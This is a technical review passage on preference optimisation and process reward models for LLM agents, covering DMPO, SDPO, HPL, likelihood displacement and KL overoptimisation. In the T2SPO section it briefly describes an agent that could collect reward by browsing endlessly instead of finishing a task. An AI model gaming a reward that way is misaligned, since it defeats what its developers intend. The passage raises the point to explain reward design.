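Only the terms for shared histories cancel. Once the trajectories diverge, their histories differ, and if one has four steps and the other seven, the two sums also have different numbers of terms. The ordinary DPO loss omits the terms that do not cancel.

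Shi and colleagues proposed direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO) to remove it. They changed the penalty from one on the agent's choices after each history to one on its state-action occupancy measure, d(s, a). This measures how often the agent both reaches history s and takes action a, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Because d is one distribution over all histories and actions together, it needs only one normalising constant:

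r(s, a) = β log(d*(s, a) / d_ref(s, a)) + β log Z

A trajectory of T steps now contributes β log Z multiplied by 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), so the term still depends on the trajectory's length. Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's discounted reward by this sum. Both trajectories then contribute β log Z, so the term cancels.

To reach a late history the agent must have taken all the earlier actions, so each action's log ratio counts once for its own step and again for every step after it. Adding these up, with steps numbered from 0, gives a DPO loss in which the log ratio at step t has the weight

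φ(t, T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

For γ = 0.9 and T = 4, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. As γ approaches 0, only the first action counts. As γ approaches 1, the decline becomes linear, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

Length still matters after this normalisation, though less than before. At γ = 0.9 the weights add up to 2.4 for a four-step trajectory and 7.2 for a twenty-step one, a ratio of three instead of five. As a side effect, actions shared by both trajectories may no longer cancel. In Song and colleagues' hair-treatment example, both agents ran the same search and opened the same product, so those two actions cancel in ordinary DPO. DMPO weights opening the product at 0.71 in the four-step success and 0.63 in the three-step failure, so it slightly reinforces an action that did not distinguish the success from the failure.

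An agent also cannot always reach the optimum that the derivation assumes. Suppose it searches once and then buys, earning a reward of 1 for the purchase and nothing for the search. With β = 0.5, the formula for d* raises the frequency of purchases relative to searches by a factor of 7.4, but the agent can make only one purchase per search. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which exists because each history contains the one before it. They also write that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn environments in general, and they present DMPO as a good approximation.

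Their main comparison with DPO used deliberately poor losing trajectories, full of repeated actions and meaningless words. The figures are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100, over three random seeds:

| Base model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 64.1 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
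| Llama 2 7B, DMPO | 66.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 63.7 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B, DMPO | 64.3 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 88.8 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by a point or two. But the largest difference in the table was a 4.1-point drop, or about six tasks out of 140, for the Llama agent on familiar ALFWorld tasks.

With the junk trajectories removed, DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop against 69.8 for ETO, 72.4 against 68.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and 61.7 against 61.1 on unfamiliar ones. Shi and colleagues did not report ALFWorld results in this setting. They found that a small γ worked best with the noisy data and a larger one with the clean data. On ScienceWorld, DPO's performance also deteriorated quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's did not. These results suggest that DMPO helps largely by giving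 less weight to the later steps, where a failing agent tends to produce its worst text. This weighting is useful with noisy data whether or not the normalising term was the real problem.

### When ordinary DPO is already correct

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that it was, reaching a different conclusion about the same loss. The paper treats each token as an action, but its argument works equally well for an agent's steps.

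In a multi-step task, a good action is one that earns a reward now or leads somewhere promising. Let V*(s) be the best total reward the agent can expect from history s onwards, after subtracting the KL penalties it will incur. If each action leads to one definite next history, the optimal policy satisfies

β log(π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

The term V*(s) is β log Z(s) under another name, where Z now includes future rewards. The normalising terms are therefore still present, but each one appears twice with opposite signs: once when the agent arrives at a history and once when it leaves. Adding up the whole trajectory removes everything in between. The value at the end is zero because no rewards follow, which leaves

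Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_1) + β Σ_t log(π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t))

Both trajectories start from the same task, so V*(s_1) cancels between them. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss over whole trajectories, with equal weights and no correction for length. The remainder that DMPO removes comes from using the single-step formula at every step, as if the optimal policy did not depend on later steps.

The result requires a shared starting point, trajectories that run to their end, and an environment that always responds to the same action in the same way. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also relies on deterministic transitions when it extends DPO to sequential problems. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the environment's randomness in the derivation, which produces an additional term that vanishes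 only when the observations are deterministic.

That term measures luck. Suppose a search on a live shopping site gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success on average, but today it brings up a sale that raises the chance to 90 per cent. The extra 0.4 is unrelated to the agent's choices, but DPO attributes it to the agent's actions. Shani and colleagues make a similar point against the token-level view, noting that the agent in a conversation does not control the text that the other person adds between its turns.

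How much this matters depends on the task. A database query or a calculation usually returns the same result each time. Xiong, Shi and colleagues trained models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, applying the loss to whole trajectories but leaving out the interpreter's output. With only a check of the final answer as feedback, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on MATH, a harder set. A newer 9-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 and 3.5 points on the same sets. These results show that DPO can work on whole trajectories of different lengths.

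The same equation covers parts of a trajectory. For a run of steps from one history to another, β times the sum of the log ratios equals the rewards earned on the way, plus V* at the end, minus V* at the start. IPR's suffix pairs start from the same history and run to the end of the task, so they meet the conditions as well as whole trajectories do. A segment that stops halfway meets them only if its label accounts for what the agent can still achieve from there. Equal length is neither necessary nor sufficient for two segments to be comparable, since segments of the same length can end in very different situations.

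Still, a correct loss does not guarantee that the agent learns which step mattered. A label on a whole trajectory constrains only the sum of its log ratios, so the agent can fit it equally well by raising the probability of the search or of the filter. *TokenRatio*, a 2026 paper on token-level training, notes that breaking up a sequence-level objective leaves the best choice after each prefix implicit. Comparing many overlapping trajectories would eventually show which step mattered, but agent datasets are small. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues offer only early evidence that DPO can divide credit correctly. In their main example, they planted a false salary and a false job title in a summary, and both errors stood out in a trained model's log ratios.

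### Segments in social dialogue

Assigning credit to segments narrows the credit problem without requiring a separate judgement of each action. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains tool-using models by reinforcement learning and assigns credit so that the segments' credits add up to the trajectory's credit. The segments' credits can differ in sign, so a useful retrieval can earn positive credit in a run that fails. The drawback is that the method depends more on the model that predicts the value at each segment boundary.

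*SDPO* (2025) applies DPO to segments of agents' conversations. Kong, Ma and colleagues tested it on SOTOPIA, which gives two agents private goals and uses a model to rate the conversation from 0 to 10 for reaching the goal and from −5 to 5 for the relationship. In one training example, an agent wants to persuade an acquaintance to go camping, but the acquaintance wants to stay in the city.

SDPO (segment-level direct preference optimisation) starts from a conversation with a low goal score. GPT-4o identifies the turn where the agent went wrong, and the agent generates five new continuations from just before that turn. If the best continuation scores higher than the original, GPT-4o picks out the part that raised the score, and SDPO pairs it with an equally long part of the original. In one example, the agent first pressed for a nearby campsite without success. In the better continuation,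 it accepted a day in the park and suggested a single night's camping later, which raised its goal score from 2 to 6. Three evaluators checked 40 pairs and, on average, judged GPT-4o's choice of turn wrong in 2 and ambiguous in about 11.

Restarting from the faulty turn avoids penalising the turns before the mistake and reduces the effect of luck. Kong and colleagues observe that if the whole conversation restarts from the beginning, a higher score may simply reflect a more agreeable partner.

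They also object that DMPO's derivation applies the discount twice and normalises for length without justification. The objection to double discounting is weaker, because the discount inside the occupancy measure cancels between the trained policy and the reference, and the remaining discount comes from choosing to compare discounted rewards. The objection to normalising is sound. When γ is close to 1, dividing by length turns a total into an average, so the model implies that people prefer the shorter of two trajectories that both earn a reward of 1.

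SDPO avoids dividing by making both segments equally long, so that the constant Z appears the same number of times on each side. But its derivation has a gap, because substituting the occupancy measure should again give earlier turns more weight (3, 2 and 1 for three agent turns), whereas the published loss weights all turns equally. Equal weights do follow from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' equation, which does not require equal lengths.

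Kong and colleagues' experiments nevertheless show segment length can matter a great deal. The table gives goal scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model talking to itself. A three-turn segment consists of an agent turn, a partner turn and another agent turn.

| Preferred turns | Dispreferred turns | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 7.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 |
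| 5 | 5 | 8.34 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | Same number | 8.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.77 |
| 5 | 3 | 8.07 |
| 1 | 3 | Training collapsed |
| 3 | 5 | Training collapsed |
| All after the mistake | All after the mistake | 8.19 |

Kong and colleagues attribute the poor results with unequal lengths to the normalising term. A simpler mechanism would explain why only two of the runs collapsed. If the dispreferred side is always longer, the model can widen every margin by making all of its own text less probable, which eventually leaves it unable to generate coherent text. When the preferred side is always longer, the model would have to make all of its text more probable, which is limited because probabilities cannot exceed one. In the last row either side may be longer, so neither shortcut works consistently.

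SDPO reached a goal score of 8.56, compared with 8.29 for ETO and 8.28 for DMPO. With GPT-4o as the partner, the three scored 8.13, 8.02 and 8.00. ETO and DMPO trained on the same pairs, so DMPO's different loss made practically no difference here, but changing which text to compare did. SDPO scored higher even though the complete conversations that ETO and DMPO learned from had higher scores than its continuations. The gains may be somewhat inflated, since GPT-4o both selected the training segments and rated the results. Each figure also comes from a single test run, and the results cover only conversation, where a good move often needs a reply and a follow-up before it helps.

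### Action groups and a curriculum

In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the usual agent benchmarks with hierarchical preference learning (HPL). They divide an expert's trajectory into action groups, ideally one for each subtask. To fetch an apple from the fridge, for instance, a household agent must walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and none of these actions achieves much alone. The imitation-trained agent produces its own group of the same length from the history at the start of each expert group. They score each group by running five rollouts from its end.

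These scores include the rest of the task, as the equation for partial trajectories requires. However, they measure what the imitation-trained agent can still achieve, while the equation uses the best possible result. HPL adds a DPO loss on the groups to three other losses: an imitation loss, a whole-trajectory loss like ETO's and a suffix loss like IPR's.

Gao and colleagues tried four ways of dividing a trajectory: into three equal parts, into groups of three actions, at steps where the agent was unusually uncertain about its next action, and into subtasks identified by GPT-4o. Their method, HPL, also trains on the pairs in order of difficulty. It sorts them into nine categories by the length of the groups and the gap between their scores. Training begins with short groups and large gaps, then adds somewhat longer groups and somewhat smaller gaps, and finally uses all the pairs.

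For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average results over three runs were:

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 85.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| HPL, subtasks from GPT-4o | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 |

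The improvement over IPR is large on ALFWorld, where tasks can take up to 30 steps, but only 1 to 1.5 points on the other two benchmarks, where the limit is ten. Meaningful subtasks seem to help the agent most in unfamiliar rooms, while the crude division into threes did at least as well in familiar rooms.

Part of the improvement comes from the order of training. In a separate ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model, HPL averaged 67.8 with the curriculum and 65.3 without it, while IPR averages 63.8, so the curriculum contributed more than the groups did. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the groups contributed more: HPL averaged 58.7 with the curriculum and 57.6 without it, against 55.5 for IPR. The curriculum may also help through repetition, because the easiest pairs appear in all three phases. The best evidence that the groups matter is that removing the group loss lowered performance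 more than removing either the trajectory or the suffix loss. None of these experiments included a baseline that compared single actions, so they show that groups improve on long suffixes but not that groups improve on pairs like CSO's.

### Whether grouping reduces noise

Gao and colleagues argue that groups also give a less noisy signal than steps, and they support this with an analysis of bias and variance. In the analysis, a group of k steps disregards everything that happens afterwards, which causes an error in the loss of at most

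2β R_max γ^k / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.9 and their own β of 0.3, keeping this error below 0.1 takes groups of 39 steps, longer than any ALFWorld task. Their experiments used groups of about three. Bringing γ closer to 1, which they consider appropriate for tasks with only a final reward, makes the required length greater still. The bound therefore says little about the experiments. Fortunately for HPL, it is also too pessimistic, because the rollouts after each group do take account of what follows.

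Variance in this analysis means how much the average loss would change from one dataset to another. Each trajectory supplies one whole-trajectory pair but several group pairs, so the average over groups varies less. The proof's comparison of groups with steps relies on an upper limit on the step-level variance. An upper limit cannot show that this variance is large, so this half of the claim remains unproved.

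Grouping steps can reduce noise in the labels because it leaves fewer points to estimate, so a fixed budget allows more rollouts at each. With 60 rollouts for a 12-step trajectory, groups of three get 15 rollouts each, whereas single steps get five. If the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time from some point, the standard error of the average is 0.22 with five rollouts and 0.13 with 15. For a given success rate and number of rollouts, the standard error is the same whether the point comes after one action or after a group of three.

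HPL kept to five rollouts per group, so the benefit was a saving in computation instead. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, IPR's step-level data took about 750,000 model calls and a little over six hours to generate. HPL's group-level data took 194,000 to 221,000 calls and between 3 hours 21 minutes and 4 hours 15 minutes, depending on how Gao and colleagues divided the trajectories. But HPL also trains on step-level pairs like IPR's, so the full method needs more computation than IPR.

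Groups can also make labels more reliable by widening the true gap in success rate between the two sides. Suppose the expert's route leads to success 70 per cent of the time, and each of three mistakes by the agent would lower this by 10 points. Comparing one action means telling 70 per cent from 60. With five rollouts on each side, the better action scores higher only 50 per cent of the time and lower 25 per cent of the time. Comparing all three actions together means telling 70 per cent from 40, and the better group scores higher 75 per cent of the time and lower 9 per cent. If only one of the three actions was a mistake, however, the gap stays at 10 points, so the label is no more reliable than before, and two harmless actions are blamed along with the mistake.

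## What goes wrong in training, and what keeps it stable

Preference training can damage an agent even when every label is right. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two log ratios, so it can fall while the preferred action becomes less likely, as long as the dispreferred action's log probability falls by more.

### When the preferred action loses probability

At its first page of results, the shopping agent has a probability of 0.2 of applying the price filter and 0.4 of buying the $55 lamp. If training cuts these to 0.05 and 0.01, the margin becomes log 10, or 2.3, and at β = 0.5 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.27. Actions that nobody compared then hold 94 per cent of the probability, up from 40 per cent. Moving both probabilities to 0.3 instead would give a better agent but a higher loss of 0.53.

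Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it in a simple setting. A model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. They fine-tuned it on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, and variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and its opposite, "Yes", became more likely. IPO, the loss with a finite target margin, gave similar results.

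This failure could not happen on a single pair if the policy were a table with one adjustable number per action, because raising the filter's number and lowering the purchase's always makes the filter more likely. Shi and colleagues conclude from the gradient that DPO and DMPO both raise the likelihood of the preferred side and lower that of the other, but this need not hold when the two sides share weights. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, its hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token against that vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the vector in the direction that separates the two words, which also raises the score of any other word that lies in that direction.

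A small example reproduces the effect. Suppose the scores of three answers depend on one shared number, and raising it by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2, lowers "No" by 1 and raises "Yes" by 1. The margin for "No" over "Never" then equals the rise in that number:

| Margin | Never | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
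| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The probability of the preferred answer holds steady at first and then collapses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a real model. The log probability of the preferred response rises slowly and then declines, while that of the dispreferred response falls throughout. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix this by changing the derivation of DPO, replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance between policies.

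Razin and colleagues' theory predicts more displacement the more alike the two responses are to the model. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and dispreferred responses, their similarity score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of H⁺. They trained models on separate groups of 512 chat comparisons with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response, as did the SDPO runs in which training collapsed.

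Displacement can defeat the purpose of training. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues had chat models answer each unsafe request twice, then trained them to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 per cent of the requests both answers were refusals, and the models were trained to prefer one refusal over the other. After DPO, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

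### Near-identical actions

Two candidate steps in an agent task often differ very little. One may click element 17 and the other element 18, or both may run the same search with one word changed. If the theory also applies to agents, such pairs should be prone to displacement, and the lost probability could go to a third click that nobody scored. The experiments used chat answers, so this is an inference. The edit-distance result is also a reason not to judge similarity by the text alone. Two clicks that differ by one digit may be quite distinct to a model that has read the page, while two differently worded searches may be nearly the same.

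The closest test on agents, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent makes several attempts at each question. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In one training run, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat at first, then declined between about steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply and training collapsed.

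Part of the cause was poor credit assignment. By training step 140, about 60 per cent of the failed attempts opened with a search that found the same documents as a successful attempt. Training therefore penalised good searches when the final answer was wrong, and the likelihood of the first action fell faster than the second's. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an action's likelihood falls, and only to the tokens responsible. Compared with plain GRPO, the penalty raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by 45 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of that gain presumably comes from avoiding the collapse.

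Step-level DPO pairs avoid this cause because each pair begins after the shared search. Whole-trajectory pairs avoid it only when the two searches match word for word and so cancel in the margin.

### Adding an imitation term

The usual remedy is to add an imitation loss on the preferred action:

L = −log σ(βm) − λ log π_θ(a⁺|s)

The new term grows as the preferred action loses probability, regardless of the rejected action's probability. In the three-answer example, with β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the two terms balance at a margin of about 0.4. "No" then keeps a probability of 0.59, but "Never" falls only to 0.20. A real network is less constrained and can often raise the preferred action's probability without reducing the margin as much.

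Xiong and colleagues added the imitation term to IPR because right actions are scarce. Suppose one right action has a probability of 0.2 and eight wrong ones have 0.1 each. If training eliminates one wrong action and the remaining actions share its probability in proportion to their own, the right action's probability rises only to 0.22. Preference pairs would have to rule out the wrong actions one at a time, while imitation raises the right action's probability directly.

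Removing the imitation term hurt IPR more than removing either of its preference losses, possibly because imitation has the stronger effect on the preferred text in the published formula. At the start of training, a DPO loss pushes up the log probability of that text with a strength of β/2. Xiong and colleagues searched β from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.05 to 0.25 for each preference loss, compared with 1 for the imitation term. Imitation therefore supplies most of the upward push, even with two preference losses. IPR may be close to imitation with a correction for known mistakes, although averaging the imitation loss over tokens, as many implementations do, would weaken the imitation term considerably.

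Choosing better pairs can work better than adding an imitation term. In the refusal experiment, the imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, but training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. For an agent, the equivalent would be to discard pairs in which both actions do much the same thing. IPR already filters out some of these pairs by requiring a margin between step scores, because equivalent actions rarely score far apart except by chance.

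### Stale pairs and fresh ones

Preference pairs collected from an imitation-trained agent contain that agent's mistakes. Once training has corrected those mistakes, the agent makes others that the old pairs do not cover. Pairs from an expert may not cover the agent's mistakes even at the start of training.

What the agent learns about an action also depends on the action it is paired with. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO update makes a response more likely when the response wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts. Turning to the next page of lamps is sensible, but if it appears in the data only as the rejected action, with the price filter preferred, training makes it less likely. The agent may then be less likely to look past the first page on a site without a filter.

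The obvious way to keep the data current is to sample both sides of each pair from the latest agent. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LiteCoder-Terminal* for agents that work on the command line. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on expert trajectories, then had it attempt each of 602 generated tasks twice. Where one attempt passed a larger share of the task's tests, they paired the two and trained on the pairs with DMPO. This improved the agent on Terminal Bench 2.0 and Terminal Bench Pro, two sets of command-line tasks. They did not train a second agent on pairs from elsewhere, so the result does not establish that on-policy pairs work better.

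In CSO's ablation, purely on-policy pairs, with both sides taken from the agent, did worst, and pairs that set an expert's success against the agent's own failure did best. Razin and colleagues found something similar with refusals. The pairs that made the models less safe came from the models themselves, while DPO on human-labelled answers from various other models caused no displacement. Fresh pairs are relevant to the agent's behaviour, but two samples from one policy tend to resemble each other and can be too similar to learn from safely.

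By contrast, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cite three studies in which adding newly sampled data was critical to performance. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, resample step-level pairs from the current policy in every round. They keep a pair only if the better step is at least about 1.5 times as likely as the worse one to lead to a right answer. On mathematics, science and logic problems, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.1 per cent with step-level pairs and 55.3 per cent with DPO on whole solutions. However, their ablations do not include a run that kept the old pairs, so we don't know how much resampling contributed.

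The evidence best supports taking the history and the mistake from the current agent. The better action can come from a stronger model, provided the agent has a reasonable chance of producing that action and can finish the task after it.

### Too far from the reference policy

Training can go on too long even when the preference pairs are well chosen. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that optimising a policy too hard against a separate, imperfect reward model can lower the policy's true quality. One might expect DPO to avoid this problem because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

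Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that has no further effect once the margin reaches a fixed target, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With loose constraints, win rates usually peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. Policies trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference at a given β and deteriorated least.

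A formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reward models also described these results well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, quality follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If R measures the gain over the starting model, the gain is back to zero at e times that distance, which means 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

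Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues offer an explanation closely related to displacement: a finite set of pairs leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose one labeller prefers the filter to the purchase and another prefers the purchase to the filter. The best margin between the two is then zero. A policy can reach it by leaving both probabilities unchanged, or by cutting both by the same factor and moving the lost probability to an action nobody compared. The researchers also trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. With all three losses, both compared paths lost probability and some unseen paths gained a good deal.

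Yet a fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a bad sign. When the reference policy was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference. Their average log ratio is then approximately

−KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

which is zero at the start and can only go down as the policy changes. In the summary experiments, quality at first improved as this average fell. The same reasoning should apply to an agent whose expert actions serve both for fine-tuning and as the preferred side of its pairs. A small fall is to be expected, so the useful check is which actions have gained.

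Agent studies such as ETO and IPR show a similar rise and fall over rounds of training. The IPR results do not include the distance from the reference model at each round, so they fit Xiong and colleagues' explanation, overfitting to a small set of tasks, equally well.

### Choosing β in practice

Agent researchers have used a fairly narrow range of β values. Xiong and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 0.5 for IPR, Shi and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 0.9 for DMPO, and Li and colleagues set β to 0.5 for CSO. None of these papers' main results shows how an agent's score changes when only β varies. The best available substitute is the seven-value comparison on summaries. It showed that β clearly affects the final distance from the reference, but it doesn't establish which value suits an agent.

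A β that works for whole trajectories may be too low for single steps, because the margin adds up over tokens. At β = 0.1, a 90 per cent preference requires a margin of 22. If the agent wrote 1,000 tokens in the preferred trajectory, raising each token's probability by 2.2 per cent is enough to reach that margin, but a single action of 100 tokens needs a rise of 25 per cent per token. Keeping the change per token the same would require a β ten times as high. This may be another reason why Song and colleagues' settings for whole trajectories ruined their step-level agent until they tightened the constraint.

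Early in training, β matters less than the gradient formula suggests. AdamW, the optimiser used for IPR, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes little. With a DPO loss alone, β mainly determines how large the preference margin gets before the gradient shrinks. If the loss also includes an imitation term, β also sets the balance between the two terms, so a value tuned for DPO alone may not suit the combined loss.

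### Freezing, refreshing or dropping the reference

When training runs over several rounds, the reference model can stay fixed at the original fine-tuned model or be updated to the latest agent. Li and colleagues use the previous round's agent for stability. Xiong, Payani and Fekri do the same, with β set to 0.1.

Refreshing lets the constraint loosen with each round. If the rewards stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, the policy after n rounds is proportional to

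π_0(a|s) exp(n r(s, a)/β)

where π_0 is the original policy. This is the policy that a single round would produce with a coefficient of β/n. In the lamp example, with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the filter, a fixed reference keeps the filter at 0.65 and the divergence at 0.47 however many rounds follow. With a refreshed reference, the filter reaches 0.93 after two rounds, at a divergence of 1.27 from the original. After five rounds the agent is exactly where β = 0.1 would have put it.

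Measuring each round separately hides much of this movement. The second round's policy has a divergence of 0.23 from the first round's. Adding this to the first round's 0.47 gives 0.70, little more than half of the true distance from the original model. Developers who refresh the reference therefore need to keep the original model and measure divergence from it as well.

There are still good reasons to refresh the reference. The DPO derivation fits best when both actions are plausible under the reference, and new pairs come from the new agent, so a refreshed reference suits them better. A fixed reference can also hold back improvements that the original agent was very unlikely to make. However, it retains a record of the starting point. If the agent has become worse at a decision since the first round, the margin against the original reference is negative and training gives that pair more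 weight. A refresh loses this record because it resets every margin to zero.

Some methods drop the reference altogether. The margin then becomes

log π_θ(a⁺|s) − log π_θ(a⁻|s)

and training concentrates on pairs that the agent currently gets wrong, regardless of where it started. This also saves the memory and computation that a second model requires. But raw log probabilities penalise length. If both actions average −0.3 per token, one of 300 tokens has a log probability of −90 and one of 100 tokens has −30, so a longer preferred action starts 60 behind. In DPO, subtracting the reference's log probabilities removes this difference. SimPO, a well-known loss without a reference, averages over tokens instead. ETO, IPR, DMPO and CSO all keep a reference, so their results offer no evidence on whether agents can do without one.

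### When to stop

Training loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no correlation between a model's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking the preference pairs. PRO-Step's experiment with retries showed an extreme mismatch in an agent, whose accuracy on the training pairs rose while its score on real questions fell by almost a third. Developers therefore need to test the agent on tasks outside the training set several times during the first pass through the data, when a loosely constrained policy may already be at its best.

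Agent researchers have mostly limited the number of training rounds in advance, to four for IPR and two for CSO. More training tasks might postpone the decline, and Xiong and colleagues suggest having GPT-4 generate them. Peng and colleagues' pipeline now does something similar, generating command-line tasks together with the tests that grade them.

Picking the best round by its test score makes a method look better than it is. On ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, a success rate of about 72 per cent has a standard error of 3.9 points. If five rounds produced equally good agents and the errors in their scores were independent, the best score would beat the average by about 4.5 points through luck alone. The bias is smaller when every agent is tested on the same tasks, because they share some of the luck. Choosing the round on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another removes the bias.

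## Training a step reward model and optimising against it

A preference pair covers only two actions. A pair made from the filter and the purchase, for example, contains no score for sorting the results by price, which the shopping agent might try later. The longer route from feedback to a policy handles new actions by training a process reward model, which learns from scored steps to predict the score of any action after any history.

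### The pipeline and its optimisers

The route has four stages:

1. The agent attempts tasks, and the developer obtains step scores from rollouts, a judge or people.
2. A second language model, with a single number as its output, learns to predict those scores from the history and the action.
3. The agent produces new actions, and the reward model scores them.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm moves the agent towards the higher-scoring actions, usually under a KL penalty.

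Developers repeat the cycle because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what it learned from.

PPO is the older of the two common algorithms. It takes the ratio w of an action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it, multiplies this by the action's advantage A, and maximises the average of

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain in the objective, which keeps each update small. PPO estimates advantages using a critic, another network trained alongside the agent to predict the value of a history.

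GRPO needs no critic, because it measures each attempt against the others at the same task. Under the formula in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a single success in four attempts gets an advantage of 1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Implementations that treat each step as a separate training example give long trajectories more influence. In an ALFWorld example from the same paper, a 50-step failure supplies 3.6 times as many training examples as a 14-step success on the same task, although each trajectory had only one outcome.

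*T2SPO* (2026) adds step credit to the step's advantage in GRPO and to the step's reward in PPO, which then passes it back to earlier steps. Credit that accumulates this way should measure the change in the estimated chance of success. If the reward were the estimate itself, an agent could earn 0.8 on each of ten pages of suitable lamps, for a total of 8, compared with 1 for buying a lamp. Rewarding the change removes this incentive to keep browsing, because the changes along a trajectory add up to the last estimate minus the first.

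### A reward model that feeds DPO

Two methods share the name AgentPRM. Choudhury (2025) describes the simpler one in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* and tests it on ALFWorld, with 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models as both agent and reward model.

The agent first attempts each training task several times. Whenever several trajectories pass through the same history and action, the method averages their final rewards, discounted for delay, to get the step score q. These attempts can all run in parallel, and nobody has to restore the environment to an earlier state. The reward model Q then learns to predict the scores by minimising

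−[q log Q(s, a) + (1 − q) log(1 − Q(s, a))]

Finally, the agent learns to maximise the average of Q(s, a) minus β times its KL divergence from the previous round's agent. Staying close matters because the reward model learned from the previous agent's trajectories.

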